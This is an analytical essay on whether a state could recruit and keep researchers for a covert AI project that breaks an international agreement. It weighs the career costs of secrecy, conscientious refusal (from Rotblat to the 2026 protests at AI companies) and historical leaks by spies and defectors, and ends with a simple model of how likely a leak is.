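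A closed city would restrict those contacts too, but with much greater drawbacks. If each member of the illustrative 1,000-person project brought an average of 1.5 relatives, the city would have 2,500 residents. They would need teachers, doctors and shop workers, all of whom would know that the city was closed. Researchers would also have to give up more than Soviet physicists did. In 1950, almost no Soviet scientist could hope for a villa, plenty of food and interesting work outside a closed city. A good AI researcher can have all three in Beijing or San Francisco and still spend evenings with friends who work elsewhere.

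Confinement might therefore work best on people with fewer alternatives, such as recent graduates from provincial universities, cluster operators and guards. The experienced researchers who are hardest to replace would be the least willing to accept it. A state could force them to come, as the Soviet Union did with some of its scientists, but even the closed cities did not prevent every defection.

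## Career costs of classified research

Scientists who do secret work can't publish, claim credit for being first, or tell a later employer what they did, even if they can live at home and travel as they like. The best measurement of these losses, from job offers to biologists, suggests that giving up publication alone was worth about 31% in extra pay. Many AI researchers work at companies that publish little, so they would probably mind that loss less than biologists do. Losing the freedom to change jobs would hurt them more than losing the chance to publish.

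### What a scientist gives up

Open science rewards people for being first. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) describes how researchers share their findings quickly in return for credit, reputation, better jobs and research funding. The second person to make a discovery usually gets much less, and someone who makes it first but tells nobody gets nothing.

Scientists in secret jobs miss the conversations at conferences where people hear about new ideas and vacancies. When they look for another job, prospective employers can't read their papers or code, and the colleagues who could vouch for them have also promised secrecy. They also lose bargaining power, because an employer has little reason to give a raise to staff who it knows can't leave for a competing offer.

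A long gap in publications is probably worse for a career in AI than in most sciences because methods change so fast. A researcher who left a secret project after five years would have no public work from several generations of models.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented the encryption that now protects online payments, but could not claim credit while Americans became famous for it.

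In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Managing these keys had become difficult for the armed forces, but almost everyone thought it was unavoidable. James Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report by an unknown author. It suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line to hide the speech, then subtract it, since only they knew what they had added. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls realising in bed one night that the recipient of a written message could also help encrypt it. He proved that this was possible but couldn't find a practical method.

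Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in 1973, six weeks after he left an unfinished doctorate at Oxford to join GCHQ. He worked out most of it at home in one evening, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and sends out their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, then devised a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listened.

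GCHQ told its allies but not the public. Academics in the United States soon had the same ideas and published them.

| Idea | GCHQ's internal report | Open publication |
|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

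Cocks learned from *Scientific American* that others had reinvented his method, now called RSA after its American inventors. Academics who had heard rumours later asked him about his work, which he found awkward. GCHQ was about to tell the story in 1987, but Singh writes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that the agency became more cautious after Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his embarrassing memoirs. Cocks announced the work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

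By the time GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography became public, the recognition had gone to the Americans, according to ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, which nominates the GCHQ work for a plaque. The US National Security Agency added Cocks, Ellis and Williamson to its Hall of Honor in 2021, according to its page *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. But Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* correctly predicted that people would not rename RSA after Cocks.

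This is an extreme case, since few secret researchers invent anything so important, and Cocks doesn't seem bitter about it. He became GCHQ's chief mathematician and thinks his career would have advanced more slowly at Oxford. But AI researchers might lose credit more often than cryptographers did. In the 1970s hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography, and academics still caught up within about six years. Thousands of people now work on training better models, so as long as open research continues, a secret project's staff should expect other people to publish the same ideas and get the credit.

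### What biologists charged for not publishing

Scott Stern, an economist then at MIT, measured what permission to publish is worth to scientists. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999, and compared the offers each person had received. Comparing the salaries of scientists who publish with those of scientists who don't would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. His sample contained 66 biologists and 166 offers, of which 123 had enough detail for the salary analysis.

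Stern estimates that offers allowing publication paid about a quarter less than other offers to the same person (−0.27 in the natural logarithm of salary). Equivalently, employers that forbade publishing paid about 31% more, or an extra $18,600 on a near-average offer of $60,000. The difference almost disappeared when Stern compared offers without accounting for who received them.

The estimated pay discount is uncertain because more than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so it depends on perhaps a dozen that didn't. It also shrank and became only marginally significant when Stern left out academic jobs. He did find similar discounts at employers that rewarded publishing or let biologists continue their earlier research, so the general pattern is more believable than the exact number.

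The 31% figure could be too low or too high for a covert AI project. It could be too low because biologists at companies that banned publishing could still tell people where they worked and resign whenever they liked, so it excludes much of what people give up by working in secret. It could be too high because a covert project doesn't need to attract the average scientist and could recruit people who care little about publishing, who would ask for less compensation. Stern also warned that biologists may have an unusually strong preference for open science.

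### What secrecy orders did to inventors' firms

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Anyone who disclosed such an invention risked up to two years in prison. The government cancelled almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the effects of the secrecy. He compared firms' patents before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications that the office had made secret.

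Firms with a higher share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mainly from small firms and firms without wartime research contracts. Large firms could move to other work, and contractors had the government as a customer.

Secrecy also slowed the people who might have built on these inventions. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, quotes an earlier version of the study, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had generally stayed secret for much longer. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new technical terms from patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of terms from patents that officials hadn't considered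 for secrecy.

The orders did protect the secrets. New words from secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war was over.

Gross studied firms, so his results are limited evidence about individual inventors. He also can't be sure that the firms invented less, since they may only have stopped applying for patents. The secrecy surprised people who had already done the work, whereas recruits to a covert project would usually know about it beforehand. The most relevant finding for AI is how long the effects lasted. Gross suggests that firms which had changed direction found it expensive to change back. A researcher who has spent years adapting methods to one hidden cluster might have similar trouble changing back.

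There seems to be no study comparing scientists' careers after classified work with those of similar colleagues who never did any. Working at Los Alamos apparently did little harm to the careers of Feynman, Glauber and Fitch, who all later won Nobel Prizes, but they could soon tell people where they had been because the American government announced the bomb in August 1945. Cocks had to wait 24 years before he could talk about his work, and a state that had broken an AI agreement might want its staff to keep theirs secret permanently.

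### How secret laboratories make up for it

Secret laboratories can copy some of the institutions of open science. Ellis writes that he "published" his proof in 1970, meaning that he wrote a report for colleagues with the right clearance. The National Security Agency has had a classified technical journal since 1956. The Soviet Union gave its weapons scientists state prizes in secret, and made Sakharov a Hero of Socialist Labour three times.

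Recognition from a small group of colleagues is better than none, but it can go to the wrong person. Ellis often described Williamson's method inside GCHQ, and people kept crediting Ellis even though he named Williamson. A small group can also miss ideas. Ellis admits that GCHQ hadn't thought of the knapsack scheme, another early form of public-key encryption, which turned out to be weak. In a covert AI project with 200 insiders, a classified journal would have at most 200 readers, and fewer under strict compartmentalisation.

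Cocks describes other attractions of secret work. People at GCHQ share half-finished ideas freely because they want a solution and don't much care whose it is, though academics need training to work like this. Staff can't take their work home. GCHQ was also one of the few places that would pay him to do something close to pure mathematics. He later set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems and keep a public career going in the other half. This works because GCHQ's existence is public, so a covert project would have to run such an institute through a cover organisation.

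Job security is another common benefit, and public servants in an acknowledged agency can usually rely on it. A recruit to a covert project has only a promise of it, which may not be enforceable in court. In 1876 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim for a Civil War spy's unpaid wages because a trial would have exposed the secret contract. Access to scarce equipment, such as thousands of chips, is worth more than such a promise because the recruit benefits from it immediately.

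### Freedom to try risky ideas

Some researchers might choose secrecy because it lets them try ideas that an open government agency would reject. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) develops a mathematical model to explain why secretive agencies such as the CIA have produced radical inventions.

In the model, a researcher and a manager both want the project to succeed. A pilot study does political damage, for example if it looks wasteful or harms someone, and so does deploying the finished invention. Whoever authorises a step suffers the full damage, while the other person suffers only a fraction because they can plead ignorance. In an open agency the manager has to approve the pilot, but in a secretive one the researcher can run it without asking and show the manager the results only if they are good.

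Suppose that a successful pilot makes the project worth 10 to each of them, and that there is a 30% chance of success. Running the pilot costs the person responsible 1.5, deploying the invention costs the person responsible 6, and the other person bears a fifth of either cost. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Manager who orders an open pilot | 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 1.5 = −0.3 |
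| Researcher who runs a secret pilot | 0.3 × (10 − 1.2) − 1.5 = 1.14 |
| Manager who doesn't ask about it | 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 0.3 = 0.9 |

The manager would refuse an open pilot but gains from a secret one, so the manager benefits from not asking questions. The researcher is willing to take the blame for the pilot because the manager will take most of the blame for the deployment.

Joseph and Poznansky apply the model to CORONA, the first reconnaissance satellite, which many people thought would never work, and to MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control, which included experiments on Americans without their consent. They expect secret research to produce more abandoned ideas than open research, along with a few radical successes. Secret research also needs what they call "unscrupulous patriots", who aren't troubled by the research but care deeply about whether the result will harm their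 country.

The only personal harm in this model is blame. It leaves out lost publications and job offers, so it can't be used to estimate how many scientists would accept those losses in exchange for more freedom. It also compares secretive agencies with open public ones, whereas an AI researcher with a strange idea can take it to a start-up. The freedom also exists only if managers don't monitor the work closely. A covert project would monitor its staff for leaks and ration its chips, so its researchers could perhaps run small experiments unnoticed, but certainly not large training runs.

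### How much extra pay would be enough?

Imagine a researcher who earns $1 million a year at an open company and joins a covert project for five years at the same salary. Outside, their pay would have risen by $50,000 each year as other companies tried to hire them. In the first year after they return, they earn $300,000 less than they would have earned by staying outside, because they can't show what they have been doing. This gap shrinks by $60,000 a year and disappears after five years. Ignoring tax and interest, the losses are:

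| Loss | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Missed raises during the project | $0 + $50,000 + $100,000 + $150,000 + $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Lower pay afterwards | $300,000 + $240,000 + $180,000 + $120,000 + $60,000 | $900,000 |
| Both | | $1,400,000 |

The project would have to pay an extra $280,000 a year, or 28%, to make up for this. If the researcher also valued publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, the project would have to pay about 59% extra. The 59% figure probably counts some of the loss twice, since one reason to publish is to attract job offers.

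The result depends mostly on how quickly the researcher's earnings recover. If the $300,000 gap never closed and they had 20 years left to work, they would lose $6.5 million in total, and the project would have to more than double their salary to make up for it. For the 450 researchers and engineers in the illustrative 1,000-person project, the extra pay would be $126 million a year in the first case and $585 million if the gap never closed. A rich state could afford either, but recruits would have to guess which case applied to them before they signed.

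### Don't AI companies already keep their research secret?

One could object that these costs are now small because many of the best AI researchers already work at companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that disclose little about their models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had started delaying important generative AI papers by six months. Researchers who badly want to publish have presumably gone elsewhere, and those who remain would lose few publications by joining a secret project.

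Giving up publication seems to be a smaller loss for AI researchers in the United States than in China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi still describe their models in detail and list the people who built them. A DeepSeek engineer who joined a secret project would therefore give up more public credit than an OpenAI engineer would.

Researchers on a project that officially doesn't exist lose both publications and the reputation that comes from working at a known laboratory. An OpenAI researcher who hasn't published for years can still put OpenAI on a CV, and a recruiter at another laboratory probably knows somebody who can say whether the researcher is any good.

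Company staff may also own shares that they can sell. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth. A state could fairly easily offer cash instead, and some recruits might prefer it.

The right to leave is much harder to replace. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher there who dislikes a new manager or has doubts about the work can start at another company within weeks. Google DeepMind has reportedly made some British staff wait up to a year before joining a competitor, but they were on full pay and knew when the wait would end.

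Staff seconded from a known company would avoid several of these losses because they would keep their shares and could name their employer. They still couldn't tell their next employer what they had really been working on, and if the state let them resign, it would be releasing someone who knew its secret.

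## Refusal on grounds of conscience or law

Money can make up for lost publications and job offers, but some people would turn down a covert project at any salary because they thought the work was wrong or feared prison. Few scientists have quit weapons or AI work for moral reasons, even among those who openly objected to it. A ban on frontier research would probably make many more refuse to start, but it would least affect people whose own government had ordered the work.

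### Joseph Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) explains the author's decision to leave, forty years after he made it. His doubts began in March 1944, when General Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally, as thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. Still, he stayed another nine months, until he was sure the Germans had given up on building a bomb.

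*Rotblat Account*, an extract published by the Nuclear Museum, lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and those who gave this reason thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

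This is only Rotblat's judgement of people who disagreed with him, and he couldn't ask them about it at the time. When he said he wanted to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dates in it were false. The chief admitted that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts probably never learned that he had left because of them.

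Counting departures also misses people who refused to join and people who objected but kept working. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, refused a place on the British mission to Los Alamos. Nobody knows how many others did the same. In July 1945, 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless surrender terms had been published and Japan had refused them.

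### Google staff and military contracts

In 2018, Google employees protested against their company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. About 4,000 signed a petition and twelve resigned, according to Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l'usage militaire de son IA*. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The data company Palantir then took over the contract, so the work continued.

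Google has since gone back to military work. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, and that December its Gemini models began to power GenAI.mil, an AI service for American defence staff. More than 600 employees wrote to Google's chief executive in April 2026 asking him to keep Gemini off the Pentagon's classified networks, and a third of them asked to remain anonymous. Google signed a deal for classified work anyway on 27 April, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. The deal doesn't let Google veto the government's lawful decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

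*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the second protest failed. Layoffs had made staff feel less secure in their jobs. After Maven, Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, and some employees didn't know about the deal because managers had never announced it. Competitors had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

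A few people left. The DeepMind researcher Alex Turner spent two months trying to prevent the deal and describes his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke in October to several DeepMind workers, some of whom had recently resigned.

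| Case | Signed an objection | Known to have left on moral grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | 70 | 1 scientist | The United States bombed Japan |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 12 | Google let the contract lapse and Palantir took over |
| Google's classified deal, 2026 | About 1,000 | Several | Google went ahead |

Most objectors stay, including some who feel strongly. The day after the deal, Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher at DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work. He was still a Google employee three months later, when he signed another open letter.

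### The letter and resignations of 2026

That letter was "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir posted online (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

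The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needed them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

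Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive signed too, and OpenAI's chief executive said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, almost a quarter of the people on the first day's list withheld their names.

Resigning costs much more. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, left Anthropic in September, two months before his shares were due to vest. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February, warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, but Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* shows that she was mainly worried about advertising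 in ChatGPT.

Some people who agreed with Coxon stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men. Evidently some people will work on a technology, or at least on making it safer, even though they think it might cause human extinction.

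The leading companies have at least 5,000 technical staff, so even if forty resigned over safety in a year, that would be less than 1%. Some who resign also stay in the field. Jan Leike quit OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and signed the 2026 letter as an employee of Anthropic.

### Would the signatories refuse a government?

A signature on "Pacing the Frontier" is weak evidence that someone would refuse to work on a covert project. The signatories acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone. A government recruiter could make the same argument to them about countries, by saying that a rival was already cheating.

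Some researchers now say they have to keep building AI because nobody can stop the others. An international agreement that seemed to be working would weaken that argument. It would provide the restraint these researchers asked for, and joining a covert project would mean breaking it. Many of them would probably refuse, including some who would never resign today, but this would depend on whether they believed that other countries were complying.

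Resignation rates also understate how many outsiders would turn down a job, because employees stay by default while candidates have to choose to join. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle 2026) describes Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids and gradually came to object to its military contracts. She used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the classified deal, but did not resign until October, about six months later. If she had known in 2023 what the company would be doing in 2026, she might never have applied. This is another reason a covert project might prefer to borrow employees from a company, since they would have to object to something their employer had already agreed to.

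Staff on a covert project would also find it hard to act together. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees wrote a joint letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the Pentagon. They argued that the pressure worked only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. At Los Alamos, Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving. A covert project would be at least as strict, so each doubter would have to decide alone and might wrongly assume everyone else was content.

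### What a ban would change

If frontier research became a crime, researchers would have to consider the risk of prison as well as their consciences. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires each country to prohibit and prevent the restricted research but lets it set the penalties, which Scher thinks could include prison sentences. Existing weapons treaties work similarly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass criminal laws that apply to their citizens anywhere in the world, and in the United States anyone who develops a biological weapon can go to prison for life.

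Scher also expects a ban to stigmatize the research, which might discourage people who thought they would never be caught. Investors would take their money elsewhere, so most of the jobs would disappear whatever researchers thought of the law.

He speculates that all these effects together would reduce effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, depending on how credible enforcement is. He doesn't derive this estimate from data, which would be hard to do because no government has ever banned a research field with this much money and this many people in it.

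The estimate also describes total effort rather than the share of researchers who would agree to work for a state. Suppose, for illustration, that lost investment removed 80% of the work and three-quarters of researchers refused to do the rest. Effort would fall to 5% of its earlier level (0.2 × 0.25). But a state with its own money and chips could replace the lost investment, leaving only the refusals. A quarter of 5,000 technical staff, or 1,250 people, would then be willing, compared with 250 if the 5% figure were applied to staff. The earlier range of 50 to 500 willing candidates worldwide may therefore be too low for a rich state, though most of the 1,250 would live in other countries.

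Some researchers might join out of curiosity about what a larger model could do, much as curiosity kept many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos.

### When the government gives the order

Criminal law deters people least when the government that would prosecute them is also their employer. The government can promise them immunity and tell them that the project is defensive, as Soviet officials told many biological weapons scientists. A researcher might reasonably conclude that work ordered by the state is not really a crime.

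History mostly supports this argument. After 2001 the CIA waterboarded prisoners, although the United States had joined a treaty against torture. Government lawyers had written opinions calling the method legal. In 2009 President Obama, who had banned it, announced that officers who had relied on those opinions in good faith would not face prosecution. South Africa did prosecute Wouter Basson, the head of Project Coast, but only after the government he had worked for was gone, and the court acquitted him.

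A promise of immunity doesn't bind other countries, which could arrest a researcher who travelled abroad, and a later government might break it. These risks would matter most to people who hoped to work abroad one day. Someone who expected to spend years under exit controls would have less reason to worry about a foreign arrest warrant.

Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence "even if directed by a superior", and encourage people to report such projects. He cites as a precedent a May 1973 order from CIA director James Schlesinger, which required all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. Their replies filled nearly 700 pages and included descriptions of break-ins and the opening of Americans' mail.

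The precedent shows that employees will report illegal work when their leader clearly wants to hear about it. Schlesinger had been director for only about three months and had little reason to protect his predecessors. A leader running a secret AI project would have strong reason to protect it, and could publicly invite such reports while telling staff to ignore the invitation.

But the declaration would make that conversation more awkward. Recruits would have heard their leader call the work a crime and have only a secret promise that it wasn't. Some would worry that the government would blame them if the project were exposed. The declaration would probably do the most good if leaders made it early, while they still intended to comply, and wrote it into law. A later government that wanted to cheat would then have to persuade each recruit that the law didn't apply to them.

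## Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

Some people who accept a job on a secret project later tell someone about it. Spies stay in their jobs and pass secrets to another state, defectors leave for another state and tell it what they know, and whistleblowers report wrongdoing to an authority, a verification body or the public. For a covert AI project with 1,000 staff, estimates of the chance of at least one such leak within three years range from about 1% to 95%, because nobody knows how often insiders talk.

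The best-known cases from weapons programmes differ widely in motive and in how long the secret lasted.

| Insider | Who received the secret | Age of the programme | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Soviet intelligence, from 1941 | About a year | Communism |
| Theodore Hall | Soviet intelligence, from 1944 | Los Alamos was 18 months old | Fear of an American monopoly |
| Mordechai Vanunu | A British newspaper, 1986 | About 28 years | Opposition to Israel's secret bomb |
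| Vladimir Pasechnik | Britain, 1989 | About 16 years | Disgust at the work |
| Ken Alibek | The United States, 1992 | About 19 years | Loss of belief in the programme |
| Hussein Kamel | UN inspectors and foreign intelligence, 1995 | About 10 years | A family feud |

### Spying out of conviction

Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, had joined the German Communist Party because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to stand up to Hitler. He fled to Britain, joined its atomic bomb project in 1941, and soon told a fellow German Communist that he had information for Moscow. He kept spying after he moved to the United States, and in 1945 he gave his courier the design of the plutonium bomb. He wrote in his confession that he had divided his mind, so that one part could be friends with his colleagues while the other spied on them.

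Theodore Hall also volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. In October 1944, aged 19 and on leave from Los Alamos, he approached a Soviet representative in New York. According to Soviet records, he said that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with an atomic bomb, and that it should at least keep up with the countries building one.

Neither man knew that the other was spying. Their accounts of the bomb design agreed, so Soviet officials could be fairly sure that the FBI hadn't planted it, and they copied it for their first test in August 1949. They would probably have built a bomb within a few more years without it. Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 pages on the Manhattan Project, but a single sentence giving the location of a secret site could expose a state that was breaking an AI agreement.

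Investigators took years to identify Fuchs and Hall. British and American investigators identified Fuchs in 1949 from decrypted Soviet telegrams, eight years after he started spying, and he confessed in January 1950 after an interrogator let him think he might keep his job. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read the telegrams. The public learned his name only in the 1990s. Governments often keep quiet about what they learn to protect their sources, so a covert project could stay out of the news long after a rival had found out about it.

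### Defectors from Biopreparat and Iraq

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that worked on making plague resistant to antibiotics. In October 1989 he went to Paris to look at laboratory equipment, contacted the British embassy and never went home. He said that he had wanted to develop medicines and that the weapons work appalled him.

Britain and the United States raised what he had told them in private with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they did not want to embarrass while the Cold War was ending. The Soviet government denied everything but let a team of British and American experts visit four sites in January 1991. Issues in Science and Technology dates the first official Russian admission to April 1992, when President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered its end.

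Alibek helped to deceive those visitors. In December 1991 he joined the return visit to the United States, expecting to find the American weapons programme the KGB had told him about, and saw only abandoned or converted buildings. He resigned soon afterwards and left for America in 1992. He had served the Soviet programme for 17 years, so a loyalty check at recruitment could hardly have predicted his departure. A project that keeps its staff by telling them a rival is cheating risks losing them if they discover that it is not.

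Both men held senior posts and could travel abroad on official business. Exit controls usually leave this gap because governments have to send someone abroad to buy equipment or meet foreigners, and they tend to send managers who know a lot.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives after a feud within the ruling family, especially with Saddam's son Uday, rather than a change of heart. He told United Nations inspectors about the programmes, but Iraq's government revealed more than he did. Officials in Baghdad, who couldn't know what he would say, led the inspectors to a chicken farm holding over half a million pages of documents and blamed him for hiding them. They also admitted to a plan, begun in 1990, to make a nuclear bomb quickly from reactor fuel.

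Kamel went home in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and was killed within days. A covert AI project would also have a few political overseers who could expose the whole project, and they might leave for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Vanunu and the press

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert. He had become critical of Israeli policy, and before losing his job in 1985 he secretly took about sixty photographs inside the plant. The *Sunday Times* of London had nuclear scientists question him and check his pictures. The scientists concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed, and the newspaper published the story on 5 October 1986.

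By then Vanunu was a prisoner. An Israeli agent had befriended him in London and persuaded him to fly to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

His disclosure had little effect on the programme. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and the American government had concluded long before 1986 that it had them. But Israel had never joined the treaty that forbids most countries to build them. Similar photographs from a state that had signed an AI agreement would be evidence of a violation, so other governments would find them harder to ignore.

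### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented AI case is a theft from an open company. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer.

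While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. When he was in China, an intern scanned his badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan boasted of experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

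In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The US Department of Justice had pointed to some evidence of a political motive. Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme promised to help China match the best computing infrastructure abroad, although founders also say such things when they want public money.

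On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts, well above the standard range of zero to six months.

In October, the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department also sanctioned the start-up investor MiraclePlus, three firms linked to it, and Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

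Ding seems to have wanted to get rich rather than to expose anyone. Someone like him could still reveal a covert project by accident, because he would have to tell investors where he learned his skills.

### Why insiders talk

Intelligence officers traditionally sort sources' motives into money, ideology, compromise (usually blackmail) and ego. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at RAND, thinks these still apply to AI staff, but that many potential sources are conflicted about their work because they think the technology may be dangerous. He expects an appeal to help the West beat China to fail to persuade some of them, and thinks they would rather hear that only the United States can make sure AI is developed carefully.

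Mulligan is giving recruiting advice and offers no data on how many sources have responded to this approach. His observation does fit with AI workers saying openly that their employers' work might kill everyone. It also suggests that a covert project would be unusually vulnerable, since a foreign intelligence officer could truthfully tell its staff that their own government had broken the agreement meant to keep them safe.

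Ego can be a security risk even inside a closed system. Issues in Science and Technology describes a Soviet scientist named Anisimov, who developed an antibiotic-resistant strain of tularemia, a bacterial disease, at a military laboratory in 1984. When he moved to a Biopreparat institute, he allegedly stole a sample because he wanted a doctorate for the work. Senior officials reportedly covered up the theft. Researchers who can't publish are similarly tempted to keep copies of their best results.

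The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving, as *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains. A state can deter defection with prison sentences or by keeping relatives at home, and other governments can encourage it, for instance by offering asylum. Neither would have had much effect on Hall, who wanted no reward and apparently thought the risk was worth taking.

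### A simple leak model

Suppose that *N* insiders each have a chance *p* of revealing the project in any year, independently of one another, and that the project lasts *T* years. The expected number of leaks is *pNT*, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − exp(−*pNT*)

At the invented rate used earlier, 0.001 leaks per insider per year, the expected number of leaks from 1,000 insiders over three years is three. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−3), or 95%.

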